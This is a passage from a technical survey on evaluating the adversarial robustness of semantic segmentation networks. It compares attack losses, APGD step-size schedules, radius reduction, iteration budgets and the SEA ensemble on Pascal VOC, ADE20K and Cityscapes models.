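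Matyasko and colleagues don't include the balanced loss in their 2026 comparison, where TsallisPGD had the best average rank for both accuracy (1.38) and mIoU (1.57). Masked cross-entropy came second for accuracy (2.43), and CosPGD came second for mIoU (2.57). On the robust Pascal VOC UPerNet at 12/255, their best fixed reweighting left an mIoU of 10.2%, while the balanced loss left 6.7% in the evaluation by Croce and colleagues. Reweighting by confidence therefore doesn't seem to replace reweighting by class. The two could also be combined, since the factor 1/N_y can multiply a Jensen-Shannon or Tsallis loss just as it multiplies a masked one. This might avoid the mask's weakness at small radii.

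Evaluators still report mIoU from attacks that ignore class sizes. For example, *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (2026) uses only mIoU to compare its attack with PGD, SegPGD, CosPGD and a fourth method. The first three don't weight pixels by class, so their mIoU figures may make a model look more robust than it is. *SegPAR* (2026) presents a black-box attack that changes only a few pixels, and attributes part of the attack's larger drops in mIoU to its class-centred design.

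### Combining several attacks into a worst case

An evaluator who has run several attacks can keep the most damaging result for each image. This gives the exact worst case for pixel accuracy, because each image contributes to the total independently. It may not for pooled mIoU, because the best choice for one image depends on the choices for the others. With three attacks and the 1,449 validation images of Pascal VOC, there are 3^1449 combinations, too many to check individually.

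Croce and colleagues search for a good combination with a greedy method:

1. For every image and attack, they record the true positives, false positives and false negatives of each class.
2. They find the single attack with the lowest mIoU over the whole test set and select it for every image.
3. They shuffle the images and go through them in that order. For each image, they check whether the result of another attack would lower the pooled mIoU, with the selections for all other images held fixed. If so, they switch.
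4. They repeat the third step until a whole round brings no improvement, usually after 5 to 10 rounds.

The search needs no further passes through the network, so it costs almost nothing compared with the attacks.

The search finds only a local optimum because it changes one image at a time. Suppose three images each have 90 road pixels and 10 pedestrian pixels. One attack turns every pedestrian pixel into road. The other turns 40 road pixels into pedestrian in each of the first two images but has no effect on the third. Applied to all three images, the attacks give an mIoU of 0.450 and 0.488 respectively, so the search starts with the first attack. Switching only the first or second image to the other attack raises the mIoU to 0.468, and switching only the third raises it to 0.632, so the search stops at 0.450. Switching the first two together would lower it to 0.430.

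The attacks do achieve the resulting mIoU, so a local optimum can only overestimate the model's robustness. Repeating the search with different shuffles takes little compute and might find a lower value, although in this example every shuffle gets stuck at the same point.

Halmosi and colleagues use a simpler method, which keeps the attack with the lowest single-image mIoU for each image, but this can raise the pooled mIoU above that of the best single attack. On an adversarially trained PSPNet, their combination of ten attacks gave a pooled mIoU of 5.37%, although one of the ten gave 5.34% by itself. The greedy method can't do worse than its best single attack, because it starts with that attack's results and accepts only changes that lower the pooled mIoU.

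Choosing between attack results for each image can lower mIoU more than weighting the loss by class. On the robust Pascal VOC UPerNet at 12/255, mIoU was 10.3% with the plain masked loss alone and 15.1% with the Jensen-Shannon loss alone. Choosing between these two attacks for each image lowered it to 6.0%, compared with 6.7% for the balanced loss alone, but took twice as many iterations. Including the balanced loss as a third option lowered it to 5.5%.

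### Whether background pixels should count

On Pascal VOC, background makes up 74% of the validation pixels, so it dominates pixel accuracy, but it is only one of the 21 classes averaged in mIoU. Halmosi and colleagues measured robustness (in percent) at 8/255 with and without the pixels whose true class is background.

| Model | Accuracy, all pixels | Accuracy, no background | Pooled mIoU, all pixels | Pooled mIoU, no background |
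|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust UPerNet | 71.8 | 53.0 | 32.8 | 43.1 |
| PSPNet trained only on SegPGD examples | 46.2 | 9.1 | 5.9 | 5.0 |

The PSPNet's accuracy of 46.2% comes almost entirely from background, and the model is nearly useless on objects. Excluding background lowers the UPerNet's accuracy but raises its mIoU. The mIoU probably rises because the exclusion also removes background pixels that the model wrongly labels as objects, which would otherwise count as false positives. In a self-driving car, such errors could mean detecting pedestrians who aren't there.

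Croce and colleagues argue that a realistic attacker would target background too. They also checked whether training a model to predict background makes it worse at other classes. They trained a UPerNet on clean ADE20K images, once with a background class and once without, and scored both versions on the other 150 classes. Accuracy was 80.2% with the extra class and 80.4% without it, and mIoU was 43.8% for both. For adversarially trained versions, the extra class lowered accuracy by 0.2 points and mIoU by 0.3 points. Counting background in the score had a much larger effect, lowering the clean model's accuracy to 75.5% and its mIoU to 41.1%.

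The evidence favours attacking background pixels and reporting scores both with and without them. The attack's loss should also include the pixels the score counts. Halmosi and colleagues left background out of the loss for minimal-perturbation attacks, such as ALMA prox, but included it for the fixed-radius attacks on Pascal VOC. Their scores over all pixels therefore put the minimal-perturbation attacks at a disadvantage.

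### Dice and other overlap losses

An attacker can also build the overlap between prediction and label into the loss. *Houdini* (Cisse, Neverova and colleagues, 2017) multiplies the task's error measure, here based on the mIoU of a single image, by a term that depends on the difference between the scores of the true and predicted outputs. On Cityscapes, its untargeted attack halved the mIoU with a root-mean-square perturbation of 0.0026, compared with 0.0037 for cross-entropy.

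The gain probably does not come from targeting mIoU. The error measure is one number for the whole image, so it scales the entire gradient by the same factor. PGD's sign step would remove this factor, and so would the normalised step that Cisse and colleagues describe for their attacks on pose estimation. The other term of the loss is a more likely cause.

The Dice coefficient, common in medical imaging, is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), which equals 2 · IoU/(1 + IoU). For one class in one image, it therefore ranks perturbations exactly as IoU does. *Robustifying deep networks for image segmentation* (2019) replaces cross-entropy with one minus the Dice coefficient in FGSM and its iterative form. To make the coefficient differentiable, a common approach is to replace the pixel counts with probabilities. If p_a is the predicted probability that pixel a belongs to the object, and y_a is 1 if it does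 and 0 otherwise, the loss is

L_Dice = 1 − 2T/S, with T = Σ p_a y_a and S = Σ p_a + Σ y_a

The derivative of the Dice loss with respect to p_a is −2(S − T)/S² at an object pixel and 2T/S² at any other pixel. With two classes, the softmax multiplies both by p_a(1 − p_a), which is also a pixel's influence under the Tsallis loss with q = 0. The Dice loss therefore reduces the influence of confidently misclassified pixels without needing a mask. It also gives pixels outside the object T/(S − T) times the weight of object pixels, and this ratio is the IoU computed from probabilities. That matches the relative weight of a false positive derived earlier, which the class-balanced bound leaves out. However, the loss uses the overlap within one image, so it targets image-wise mIoU rather than the pooled score.

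Neither Croce and colleagues nor Matyasko and colleagues include a Dice loss in their comparisons, so it is unclear how it would perform against the balanced masked loss. *Susceptibility of Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Segmentation Models* (2024) shows that the loss used in training isn't always the best one for an attack. In its FGSM attacks on four networks for MRI scans, binary cross-entropy consistently lowered the Dice coefficient more than the training loss did. But FGSM takes only one step, so this result is weak evidence about longer attacks, in which flipped pixels can accumulate. *DARD* (2025) combines a Dice loss with SegPGD's weighting in an attack called Dice Projected Gradient Descent, but applies it to image classifiers, which don't produce segmentation maps whose overlap could be measured.

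## Setting the step size, the radius and the number of iterations

A loss only supplies a gradient, so an attack also needs an optimiser, and two optimisers can give very different estimates of robustness with the same loss. For example, Croce and colleagues ran the SegPGD loss in plain PGD with a fixed step size, while Matyasko and colleagues ran it in APGD with a radius that shrinks during the attack. Both used 300 iterations and the same three robust models. The table gives the remaining pixel accuracy (in percent), with plain PGD before the slash and APGD after it.

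| Radius | UPerNet, Pascal VOC | UPerNet, ADE20K | Segmenter, ADE20K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 88.7 / 88.7 | 55.9 / 55.9 | 57.3 / 55.5 |
| 8/255 | 74.2 / 73.0 | 28.5 / 28.4 | 38.5 / 34.3 |
| 12/255 | 45.3 / 35.9 | 5.5 / 5.3 | 17.4 / 10.4 |

The second optimiser lowers accuracy by up to 9.4 points, mostly at the larger radii, but makes almost no difference on the ADE20K UPerNet. Differences in code probably explain little of this, because both groups also ran masked cross-entropy in APGD with a shrinking radius, and their results on these models differ by at most 0.7 points. The table doesn't separate the effects of APGD's step-size rule and the shrinking radius, because the two optimisers differ in both.

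### Fixed step sizes

With a fixed step, PGD moves each colour value by the same amount at every iteration. If the step is large, the attack crosses the allowed range quickly but can't settle on a good value. Suppose the loss is highest when a colour value is 3 levels above the clean image, and the step is 2.5 levels. Starting from the clean value, the attack moves it to 2.5, then 5, then back to 2.5, and so on. A step of 0.1 levels would get much closer, but would need 160 iterations to move a value from −8 to +8.

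For their SegPGD and CosPGD baselines, Croce and colleagues used a different step at each radius.

| Radius | Step (0 to 1 scale) | Step in colour levels | Step as a share of the radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25/255 | 0.0008 | 0.20 | 82% |
| 0.5/255 | 0.0009 | 0.23 | 46% |
| 1/255 | 0.001 | 0.26 | 26% |
| 2/255 | 0.002 | 0.51 | 26% |
| 4/255 | 0.003 | 0.77 | 19% |
| 8/255 | 0.005 | 1.28 | 16% |
| 12/255 | 0.006 | 1.53 | 13% |

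Only the step sizes for radii of 4/255 and 8/255 come from a search, and the extrapolated ones look doubtful at the smallest and largest radii. At 0.25/255, three steps can cross the whole allowed range, so the attack can hardly make fine adjustments. At 12/255, the chosen step was also the largest in the search, so a larger one might have done better. Gu and colleagues used 0.01 at a radius of 8/255, twice the best value found in the search at that radius. An evaluator who has to use a fixed step should therefore tune it for each radius, and preferably for each loss.

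Running more iterations doesn't make up for a fixed step size. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 iterations on several robust classifiers, using seven fixed step sizes between a hundredth of the radius and twice the radius. With every step size, the loss levelled off below the value that APGD reached. The number of iterations alone is therefore a poor measure of an attack's strength.

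### How APGD sets its own step

APGD starts with large steps to explore the allowed set and shortens them when progress stalls. The user chooses only the number of iterations. Each iteration after the first has two parts:

z = Π( xₜ + η · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) )

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + 0.75 · (z − xₜ) + 0.25 · (xₜ − xₜ₋₁) )

Here η is the current step size, and Π keeps every value within the radius and between 0 and 1. The first line is an ordinary PGD step. The second line takes three quarters of that step and adds a momentum term, which is a quarter of the previous movement.

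The first step size is twice the radius, so a single PGD step can move a colour value from one end of its range to the other. Momentum dampens these swings. Suppose the radius is 8 levels and a colour value stayed at its clean level in the last iteration. If the gradient is positive, z is +8 and the value moves to +6. If the gradient then turns negative, z is −8 and the value moves by 0.75 × (−14) + 0.25 × 6 = −9, to −3. Without momentum, it would have moved to +8 and then to −8.

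APGD reviews the step size at fixed checkpoints, which lie closer together towards the end of the run. With 300 iterations, they fall at iterations 66, 123, 171, 210, 240, 261, 279 and 297. At each one, APGD halves the step if either of these conditions holds:

1. The loss rose in fewer than 75% of the iterations since the last checkpoint.
2. The step stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far hasn't improved since then.

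The second condition detects cycles. If the loss kept rising slightly three times and then falling back to where it started, it would never trigger the first condition. After halving the step, APGD restarts from the image with the highest loss so far, because a short step is only useful near a good point. If it halves the step at all eight checkpoints, the step falls from twice the radius to 1/128 of the radius.

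The checkpoints depend on the planned number of iterations, so a long run stopped early differs from a short run. After 100 iterations of a 300-iteration run, APGD has passed only one checkpoint, and its step is still at least as large as the radius. A 100-iteration run would have passed all eight. Croce and Hein found that with a larger iteration budget, the loss rises more slowly at first but ends higher. An evaluator therefore needs a separate run for each budget to show how accuracy depends on it.

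On classifiers, APGD's adaptive step size is modestly better than a well-chosen fixed step. Croce and Hein attacked 43 models with cross-entropy, using APGD and six versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum). APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. It lowered average robust accuracy to 54.00%, compared with 54.84% for the best single version of PGD. Most of the exceptions were models with gradient masking, where a constant step of twice the radius worked best.

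### When success lowers the loss

APGD uses the loss value to measure progress, and to choose which image to go back to and which to report. All three uses assume that the loss rises as the attack succeeds, but several losses designed for segmentation break this assumption.

APGD works on the assumption that a higher loss means a better attack. Masked cross-entropy breaks this assumption most abruptly, because it drops when a pixel becomes misclassified. If APGD relied on this value, it would treat that step as a failure. The next time it halved the step size, it would return to an image in which the pixel was still correct, undoing the flip. Croce and colleagues therefore mask only the gradient and measure APGD's progress by the cross-entropy of all pixels. That value rises when a pixel flips but, as with any plain cross-entropy attack, the image with the highest value may not have the most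 misclassified pixels.

A short derivation shows that the CosPGD loss has a similar problem. The loss at a pixel is p_y/‖p‖ · (−log p_y). With K classes, ‖p‖ is at least 1/√K, so the loss is at most √K · p_y · (−log p_y), which approaches 0 as p_y does. With two classes, ‖p‖² is p_y² + (1 − p_y)², and setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

1 + 1/log p_y = p_y(2p_y − 1) / (p_y² + (1 − p_y)²)

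The solution is p_y of about 0.415, as given earlier, where the loss is about 0.51. The loss therefore rises until just after the pixel flips and then falls, as this table for two classes shows.

| p_y | Cross-entropy | Masked cross-entropy | CosPGD | Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| 0.415 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
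| 0.2 | 1.61 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| 0.02 | 3.91 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.64 |

Suppose an attack on two pixels produces an image where both pixels have a p_y of 0.55, and later one where both have a p_y of 0.1. The first image has no misclassified pixels and a total CosPGD loss of 0.93. The second has two misclassified pixels and a loss of 0.51. A program that keeps the image with the highest CosPGD loss would report the first image, where the attack failed.

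The derivation applies to the softmax form of CosPGD that Agnihotri and colleagues settled on. In the sigmoid form, the loss has no upper limit. If the true logit stays at 0 while the wrong one rises from 0 to 10, the loss rises from 0.49 to 4.47. But if the wrong logit stays at 0 and the true one falls from 0 to −10, the loss falls almost to 0.

It is unclear how much the choice of image matters in practice. Croce and colleagues kept the highest-loss image when they ran CosPGD, and their result on the Pascal VOC UPerNet at 12/255 was far weaker than the one Matyasko and colleagues obtained in APGD. But Croce and colleagues also used a fixed step and the sigmoid form, so the image they kept may explain only a small part of the difference.

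Losses that change during the attack cause a different problem, because their value can rise while the image stays the same. Under SegPGD, the summed loss of the three-pixel example is 0.65 when λ is 0 and 2.20 when λ is 0.475. Under the Tsallis loss, it is 0.66 when q is −2 and 4.56 when q is 1. The Tsallis loss rises with q for any pixel whose true-class probability p_y is below 1, because L_q is the area under the curve t^(−q) between p_y and 1. This drift makes later images score higher than earlier ones and helps an attack pass APGD's first test without making progress. One remedy is to store the true-class probabilities and predicted labels of the best image and recompute its loss with the current λ or q before each comparison, which needs no extra pass through the network.

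The simplest way to choose the final image is to count the misclassified pixels at every iteration and keep the image with the most. This doesn't require the loss, because the network's output already contains the predicted labels. If the target is mIoU, the program can instead keep the image with the lowest sum of TP_si/N_s over the classes, which is that image's part of the upper bound on mIoU. Plain cross-entropy and the Jensen-Shannon loss are more suitable for adjusting the step size, because they rise steadily as p_y falls, while the count changes only when a predicted label does.

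### Starting with a larger radius

Croce and colleagues noticed in early experiments that the attack sometimes got stuck, whichever loss they used. Raising the radius eventually reduced accuracy to zero, so they concluded that the gradients were informative and that gradient masking wasn't the cause. Their remedy is radius reduction. For a target radius ε, the attack has three stages:

1. It spends 30% of its iterations at a radius of 2ε.
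2. It projects the result onto a radius of 1.5ε and spends another 30% there.
3. It projects that result onto ε and spends the remaining 40% there.

For 300 iterations and a target radius of 8/255, this means 90 iterations at 16/255, 90 at 12/255 and 120 at 8/255. The projection limits the change to each colour value separately. A change of +14/255 at the end of the first stage becomes +12/255 at the start of the second, while a change of −5/255 stays the same.

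The images from the first two stages may exceed the permitted radius, so only those from the last stage are valid results. A program that tracks the best image has to reset its record when the last stage begins. Otherwise it could report an image that exceeds the radius, making the segmentation model look less robust than it is.

Croce and Hein (2021) introduced the method in *Mind the Box* to attack classifiers under an l1 limit, which caps the sum of all the changes to an image. They used radii of 3ε, 2ε and ε, with the iterations split in the same 3:3:4 ratio. They reasoned that the points with the highest loss probably lie on low-dimensional faces of the allowed set, where most colour values don't change, and that an attack may need many iterations to find them. The same points lie inside any larger l1 ball, so an attack that starts with a larger radius can reach them more easily.

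This argument doesn't carry over well to the l-infinity limit, where sign steps take colour values to the edge of the allowed range within a few iterations. A more plausible explanation for segmentation is that the larger radius gives a better starting point. On the robust Pascal VOC UPerNet, masked cross-entropy leaves 74.0% of pixels correct at 8/255 but only 31.5% at 12/255. An attack with a target of 8/255 therefore passes through a stage where it can flip most pixels. Many of them become correct again as the radius shrinks, but the last stage may still start with more misclassified pixels than it would from a random start.

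Croce and colleagues compared three ways to spend 300 iterations on this UPerNet, at 8/255 and 12/255: a single run at a constant radius, three random restarts of 100 iterations each, and a single run with radius reduction. Radius reduction left the fewest pixels correct for almost every loss, with the largest gains at 12/255. It also gave the lowest mIoU in every case and improved the combined result of all the losses. This is good evidence for the method, though it comes from one model and doesn't show whether 2ε and 1.5ε are the best starting radii.

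Radius reduction can also interact with a loss that changes over time. If TsallisPGD's sweep of q spans the whole run, q has already risen from −2 to −0.2 when the last stage begins. The attack then focuses on the most confident pixels only in the earlier stages, while the radius is still larger than permitted. Dividing the iterations differently between the stages would change which loss the attack uses within the permitted radius.

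### Why restarts help less than they do for classifiers

A classifier makes one decision per image, so an evaluator can count the image as broken if any restart succeeds. If each restart had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of three would succeed 87.5% of the time.

Restarts of a segmentation attack don't combine in this way. Suppose two restarts each leave 30% of an image's pixels correct, and only 10% stay correct under both. The evaluator still has to choose one of the two perturbed images, so the accuracy is 30%. Adding the perturbations wouldn't reliably solve this, because the sum could exceed the radius and the changes could cancel out.

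The results of whole evaluations vary little with the random start. Over three seeds on the Pascal VOC UPerNet, the accuracy under SEA, the ensemble of three APGD runs with different losses, was 71.7% at 8/255 (standard deviation 0.3 points) and 28.1% at 12/255 (0.2 points). A difference of a few tenths of a point between two optimisers could therefore be due to chance. Restarts could still be useful, since large differences on single images can average out over 1,449 of them.

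### How many iterations are enough

Croce and colleagues ran SEA on the same UPerNet with 50, 100, 200, 300 and 500 iterations per loss. Accuracy and mIoU fell substantially between 50 and 300 iterations. Going from 300 to 500 lowered them by only about 0.1 points at both 8/255 and 12/255, which is less than the variation between seeds, so Croce and colleagues settled on 300.

This result comes from one robust model at two radii, so anyone testing another model or a larger radius should repeat the comparison rather than assume that 300 iterations are enough.

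When one attack plateaus, a different attack may still lower accuracy further. Matyasko and colleagues combined runs with several constant values of q and left 27.2% of pixels correct at 12/255, compared with 28.1% for SEA. They used more computation than SEA does, but the extra 200 iterations per loss had improved SEA's result by only about 0.1 points. Once each run has about 300 iterations, adding another loss is probably a better use of computation than extending the runs.

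### What an evaluation costs

Each iteration of PGD or APGD needs one forward pass through the network, to compute the loss, and one backward pass, to compute the gradient. The number of these pairs measures the amount of computation independently of the hardware. The table gives this number for the 1,449 validation images of Pascal VOC at a single radius. The last column assumes a speed of 20 pairs per second, for illustration.

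| Attack | Pairs of passes per image | Pairs for 1,449 images | Time at 20 pairs per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-step PGD | 20 | 28,980 | 24 minutes |
| One run of 300 iterations | 300 | 434,700 | 6 hours |
| SEA (three runs of 300) | 900 | 1,304,100 | 18 hours |
| SEA with 500 iterations per run | 1,500 | 2,173,500 | 30 hours |

SEA takes 45 times as much compute as 20-step PGD, and testing at three radii triples the total to about 3.9 million pairs of forward and backward passes. Choosing between SEA's three results for each image adds almost no compute.

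A single strong run is a reasonable compromise at small radii. On the Pascal VOC UPerNet, SEA with 900 iterations lowers pixel accuracy only 0.1 points more than TsallisPGD with 300 at 4/255, but the gap grows to 1.1 points at 8/255 and 2.6 at 12/255. The gap can be larger for mIoU, partly because SEA includes a class-balanced loss. At 12/255, TsallisPGD reduces mIoU to 9.7% and SEA reduces it to 5.5%.

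Segmentation attacks need longer runs than attacks on classifiers, but not necessarily more iterations in total. AutoAttack, the test suite that Croce and Hein built for classifiers, uses 100 iterations per gradient-based run, a third as many as a run in SEA. But it has 19 such runs: one of APGD with cross-entropy, nine of APGD with a second loss and a different target class each time, and nine of FAB, an attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation. These total 1,900 iterations per image, more than twice SEA's 900, and a black-box attack adds 5,000 forward passes.

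Each iteration takes more computation in segmentation, however. A 473-by-473 crop has 671,187 colour values, about 218 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image, which researchers often use to test classifiers. A segmentation attack also usually needs all its iterations because it still has pixels to flip, whereas an evaluator can stop attacking a classifier's image as soon as the label is wrong.

Results on classifiers also favour varying the attack over repeating it. On one of the models that Croce and Hein tested, earlier researchers had used a version of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 iterations, or up to 36,000 iterations per image. AutoAttack's estimate of the model's robust accuracy was within 0.03 points of theirs.

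### When a short run is enough

A short attack can prove that a model is vulnerable, because any perturbation within the radius that ruins the output is a valid counterexample, however the attacker found it. But it can't show that a model is robust, and comparing models with it may rank them in the wrong order. The table gives the mIoU (in percent) that Gu and colleagues measured for four PSPNets on Cityscapes under plain PGD at a radius of 8/255.

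| Training | 10 iterations | 20 | 40 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal images only | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| With three-step PGD attacks | 28.8 | 17.3 | 9.3 | 4.0 |
| With three-step SegPGD attacks | 33.5 | 25.2 | 19.2 | 13.0 |
| With seven-step PGD attacks | 26.0 | 24.8 | 23.9 | 22.8 |

Ten iterations are enough for the undefended model, whose mIoU is already down to 1.0%, but they give a misleading ranking of the other three. The model trained on seven-step attacks looks the least robust of the three after ten iterations and is still slightly behind the model trained on three-step SegPGD attacks after 20, but after 100 its mIoU is almost ten points higher than that of any other model. The small decline in the last row doesn't prove that the model is robust, because Gu and colleagues used a fixed step, and attacks with a fixed step can level off early.

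A short attack is enough for undefended models except at small radii. At 0.25/255, a normally trained UPerNet on Pascal VOC still classified 71.2% of pixels correctly after 300 iterations of APGD with masked cross-entropy, close to the robust version's 74.0% at 8/255. SegPGD and CosPGD with fixed steps left the normally trained model with 74.0% and 76.6%, so the choice of attack still mattered. To find the radius at which an undefended model starts to fail, an evaluator should therefore use the same optimiser and budget as for a robust model.

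## Judging whether the attack is strong enough

In 2021, Xu and colleagues published dynamic divide-and-conquer adversarial training (DDC-AT), a defence that trains a network on both clean and attacked images using additional branches. They tested it with attack settings much like those used for classifiers, and the models seemed robust. Later groups ran stronger attacks on the released models. The table shows the result for the DDC-AT version of PSPNet on Pascal VOC at a radius of 8/255. The model's mIoU on clean images is about 76%.

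| Attack | Iterations | mIoU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 10 | 28.5 |
| PGD | 20 | 19.0 |
| PGD | 40 | 14.3 |
| PGD | 100 | 10.5 |
| SegPGD, fixed step | 300 | 1.3 |
| Masked cross-entropy, APGD | 300 | 0.0 |
| SEA | 3 × 300 | 0.0 |

Gu and colleagues ran the four PGD tests, and Croce and colleagues ran the other three. An evaluator who stopped at ten iterations would report that the model keeps more than a third of its clean mIoU, even though an attacker can reduce its mIoU to zero.

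Adding more attacks to the test doesn't help if they are all weak. Gu and colleagues also tried three other attacks from work on classifiers, and these left the same model with an mIoU between 39.7% and 67.8%. The highest figure comes from DeepFool. Against that attack, DDC-AT was the most robust of the five defended PSPNets they compared, but it was the least robust against PGD with 100 iterations.

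The defence has some effect, but only at much smaller radii. Under the strongest attack from Matyasko and colleagues, the DDC-AT model classifies 67.0% of pixels correctly at 0.25/255, compared with 32.4% for a normally trained PSPNet. At 1/255, the figures are 2.3% and 0.1%.

### Raising the iterations and the radius

The simplest check is to run the attack for longer. From one PGD test to the next, the mIoU fell by 9.4, 4.7 and 3.8 points. It was still falling at 100 iterations, so the final 10.5% must overestimate the model's robustness. An evaluator should keep doubling the iterations, with a separate run for each budget, until the mIoU changes by less than it varies between random starts. This levelling off is necessary but does not prove that the attack is strong enough, because an attack with a fixed step size can level off early.

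The second check is to raise the radius. The next table gives the DDC-AT model's pixel accuracy (in percent) under four of the attacks that Croce and colleagues ran for 300 iterations.

| Attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CosPGD, fixed step | 7.1 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| SegPGD, fixed step | 3.9 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| Jensen-Shannon, APGD | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Masked cross-entropy, APGD | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

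Quadrupling the radius hardly helps the two attacks with fixed steps. The last two rows show that perturbations can flip nearly every pixel, so the few percent that stay correct in the first two rows are due to stalled attacks, not a robust model. Croce and colleagues write that SegPGD still signals robustness at 2/255. That seems too strong for a model with 3.9% of its pixels correct, but accuracy that barely falls as the radius grows is a useful warning that the attack has stalled.

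If the evaluator keeps raising the radius, accuracy should eventually reach zero, because at a radius of 1, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the attacker can replace the image with any other image. In Pascal VOC, 74% of validation pixels are background, so an attack that only makes the model label everything as background leaves about 74% of pixels correct. If accuracy levels off near that figure, the attack has probably reached that point and stopped making progress.

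An attack can pass this check and still be weak at the radius that matters. On the robust UPerNet for ADE20K, APGD with plain cross-entropy leaves 57.5%, 35.2% and 13.2% of pixels correct at 4/255, 8/255 and 12/255. Accuracy falls steadily towards zero, so an evaluator would have no reason to suspect the attack. But the best loss in the same comparison leaves only 27.5% of pixels correct at 8/255. The evaluator has to change the loss to find this kind of weakness.

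### SEA as a procedure

The Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA) of Croce and colleagues makes the change of loss part of a fixed routine:

1. Run APGD with masked cross-entropy on every validation image for 300 iterations, starting from a larger radius than allowed and shrinking it.
2. Repeat this with the class-balanced masked loss and again with the Jensen-Shannon loss.
3. For pixel accuracy, keep the result that leaves the fewest correct pixels in each image.
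4. For mIoU, choose among the three results with the greedy search over the whole test set.

The last two steps can select different perturbed images, so the Pascal VOC UPerNet's 71.7% accuracy and 34.6% mIoU under SEA at 8/255 are separate worst cases.

Croce and colleagues report the three losses separately for six robust models, so readers can see how much combining them adds. For each score, the table gives the range across the six models of the difference between SEA and the best single loss for that model and score.

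| Radius | Further drop in accuracy (points) | Further drop in mIoU (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0.1 to 0.8 | 0.0 to 0.7 |
| 8/255 | 0.9 to 2.8 | 0.2 to 3.8 |
| 12/255 | 0.6 to 3.6 | 0.2 to 1.3 |

These gains over the best single loss are modest, but an evaluator can't know which loss is best without running all three. Jensen-Shannon lowers accuracy most at 4/255, and masked cross-entropy does at 12/255. Jensen-Shannon alone can leave accuracy 11.4 points higher than SEA does, while masked cross-entropy alone leaves it at most 3.6 points higher. Masked cross-entropy is therefore the safer choice for an evaluator who wants to measure accuracy and can run only one of the three.

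A loss that is weak alone can still be useful in the ensemble. On the Pascal VOC UPerNet at 12/255, Jensen-Shannon is the weakest of the three losses, leaving 38.6% of pixels correct, but removing it from SEA raises the accuracy from 28.1% to 31.6%. Removing the class-balanced loss, which leaves 36.9% correct when used alone, raises it only to 29.4%. Jensen-Shannon apparently succeeds on images where the two masked losses, which resemble each other, both do badly.

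Part of the gain may come from having three attempts at each image. Croce and colleagues repeated their evaluation with three random seeds but reported only means and standard deviations. Running masked cross-entropy three times and keeping the worst result for each image would show how much of the gain depends on using different losses.

### Six losses with the same optimiser

In 2026, Matyasko and colleagues published the cleanest comparison of losses so far. They ran APGD with six losses, each for 300 iterations with one random start and a shrinking radius. They tested seven models at three radii each, for a total of 21 settings. Four of the models are PSPNets, one normally trained and one trained with DDC-AT for each of Cityscapes and Pascal VOC, which they attacked at radii up to 1/255. The other three are robust models that Croce and colleagues trained, a UPerNet for Pascal VOC and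 a UPerNet and a Segmenter for ADE20K, which they attacked at radii of 4/255, 8/255 and 12/255.

Matyasko and colleagues ranked the losses from 1 (strongest) to 6 in each of 21 settings and averaged the ranks. The table shows these average ranks next to the average scores (in percent) over the same settings, based on their published results.

| Loss | Average rank, accuracy | Average accuracy left | Average rank, mIoU | Average mIoU left |
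|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsallis, q from −2 to 1 | 1.38 | 29.2 | 1.57 | 13.3 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 2.43 | 29.5 | 2.76 | 13.6 |
| CosPGD | 2.81 | 29.8 | 2.57 | 13.7 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 3.71 | 31.0 | 3.86 | 14.3 |
| SegPGD | 4.05 | 32.2 | 3.52 | 14.5 |
| Cross-entropy | 5.95 | 39.5 | 5.86 | 17.9 |

The ranks exaggerate the differences between the top losses, because a lead of 0.1 points counts as much as a lead of ten. The top three losses are within 0.7 points of each other in average accuracy, and only plain cross-entropy's last place is beyond doubt.

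Measured by accuracy, the Tsallis loss wins outright in nine settings, ties for first in seven and is beaten in five. Six of the nine wins are by 0.1 or 0.2 points, and the largest is by 0.8. Masked cross-entropy beats it by the widest margin, 1.4 points, on the Cityscapes DDC-AT model at 1/255. When Croce and colleagues ran attacks on the Pascal VOC UPerNet with three seeds, the accuracy under a single loss had a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.4 points, so many of the wins could reverse in a second run.

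The two groups of models show a more reliable pattern. On the three robust models, the Tsallis loss is best or tied for best in accuracy in all nine settings, and it leaves 41.9% of pixels correct on average, compared with 42.9% for masked cross-entropy. On the four PSPNets, masked cross-entropy is slightly stronger, leaving 19.4% correct compared with 19.7% for the Tsallis loss. Since robust models are the ones that need a strong attack, the Tsallis loss is a reasonable first choice for a single run. However, Matyasko and colleagues chose its schedule on validation images from the same three datasets but did not tune the other losses this way.

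### Why SegPGD and CosPGD changed places

Matyasko and colleagues rank CosPGD above SegPGD, whereas Croce and colleagues had earlier found SegPGD stronger on nearly every model. The table gives both groups' results for the Pascal VOC UPerNet at 12/255, written as pixel accuracy/mIoU.

| Loss | Fixed step (Croce and colleagues) | APGD (Matyasko and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| SegPGD | 45.3 / 15.8 | 35.9 / 11.6 |
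| CosPGD | 56.6 / 26.4 | 34.6 / 12.6 |

Measured by accuracy, SegPGD leads by 11.3 points with a fixed step but trails by 1.3 points in APGD. Its lead in mIoU shrinks from 10.6 points with a fixed step to 1.0 point in APGD.

The optimiser explains only part of this, because Croce and colleagues also used the sigmoid form of CosPGD, which leaves 47.4% of pixels correct with APGD. Moving from a fixed step to APGD therefore lowers accuracy by about 9 points for each loss, and the other 12.8 points of CosPGD's drop come from replacing the sigmoid with softmax. With the sigmoid, CosPGD would have remained weaker than SegPGD with either optimiser.

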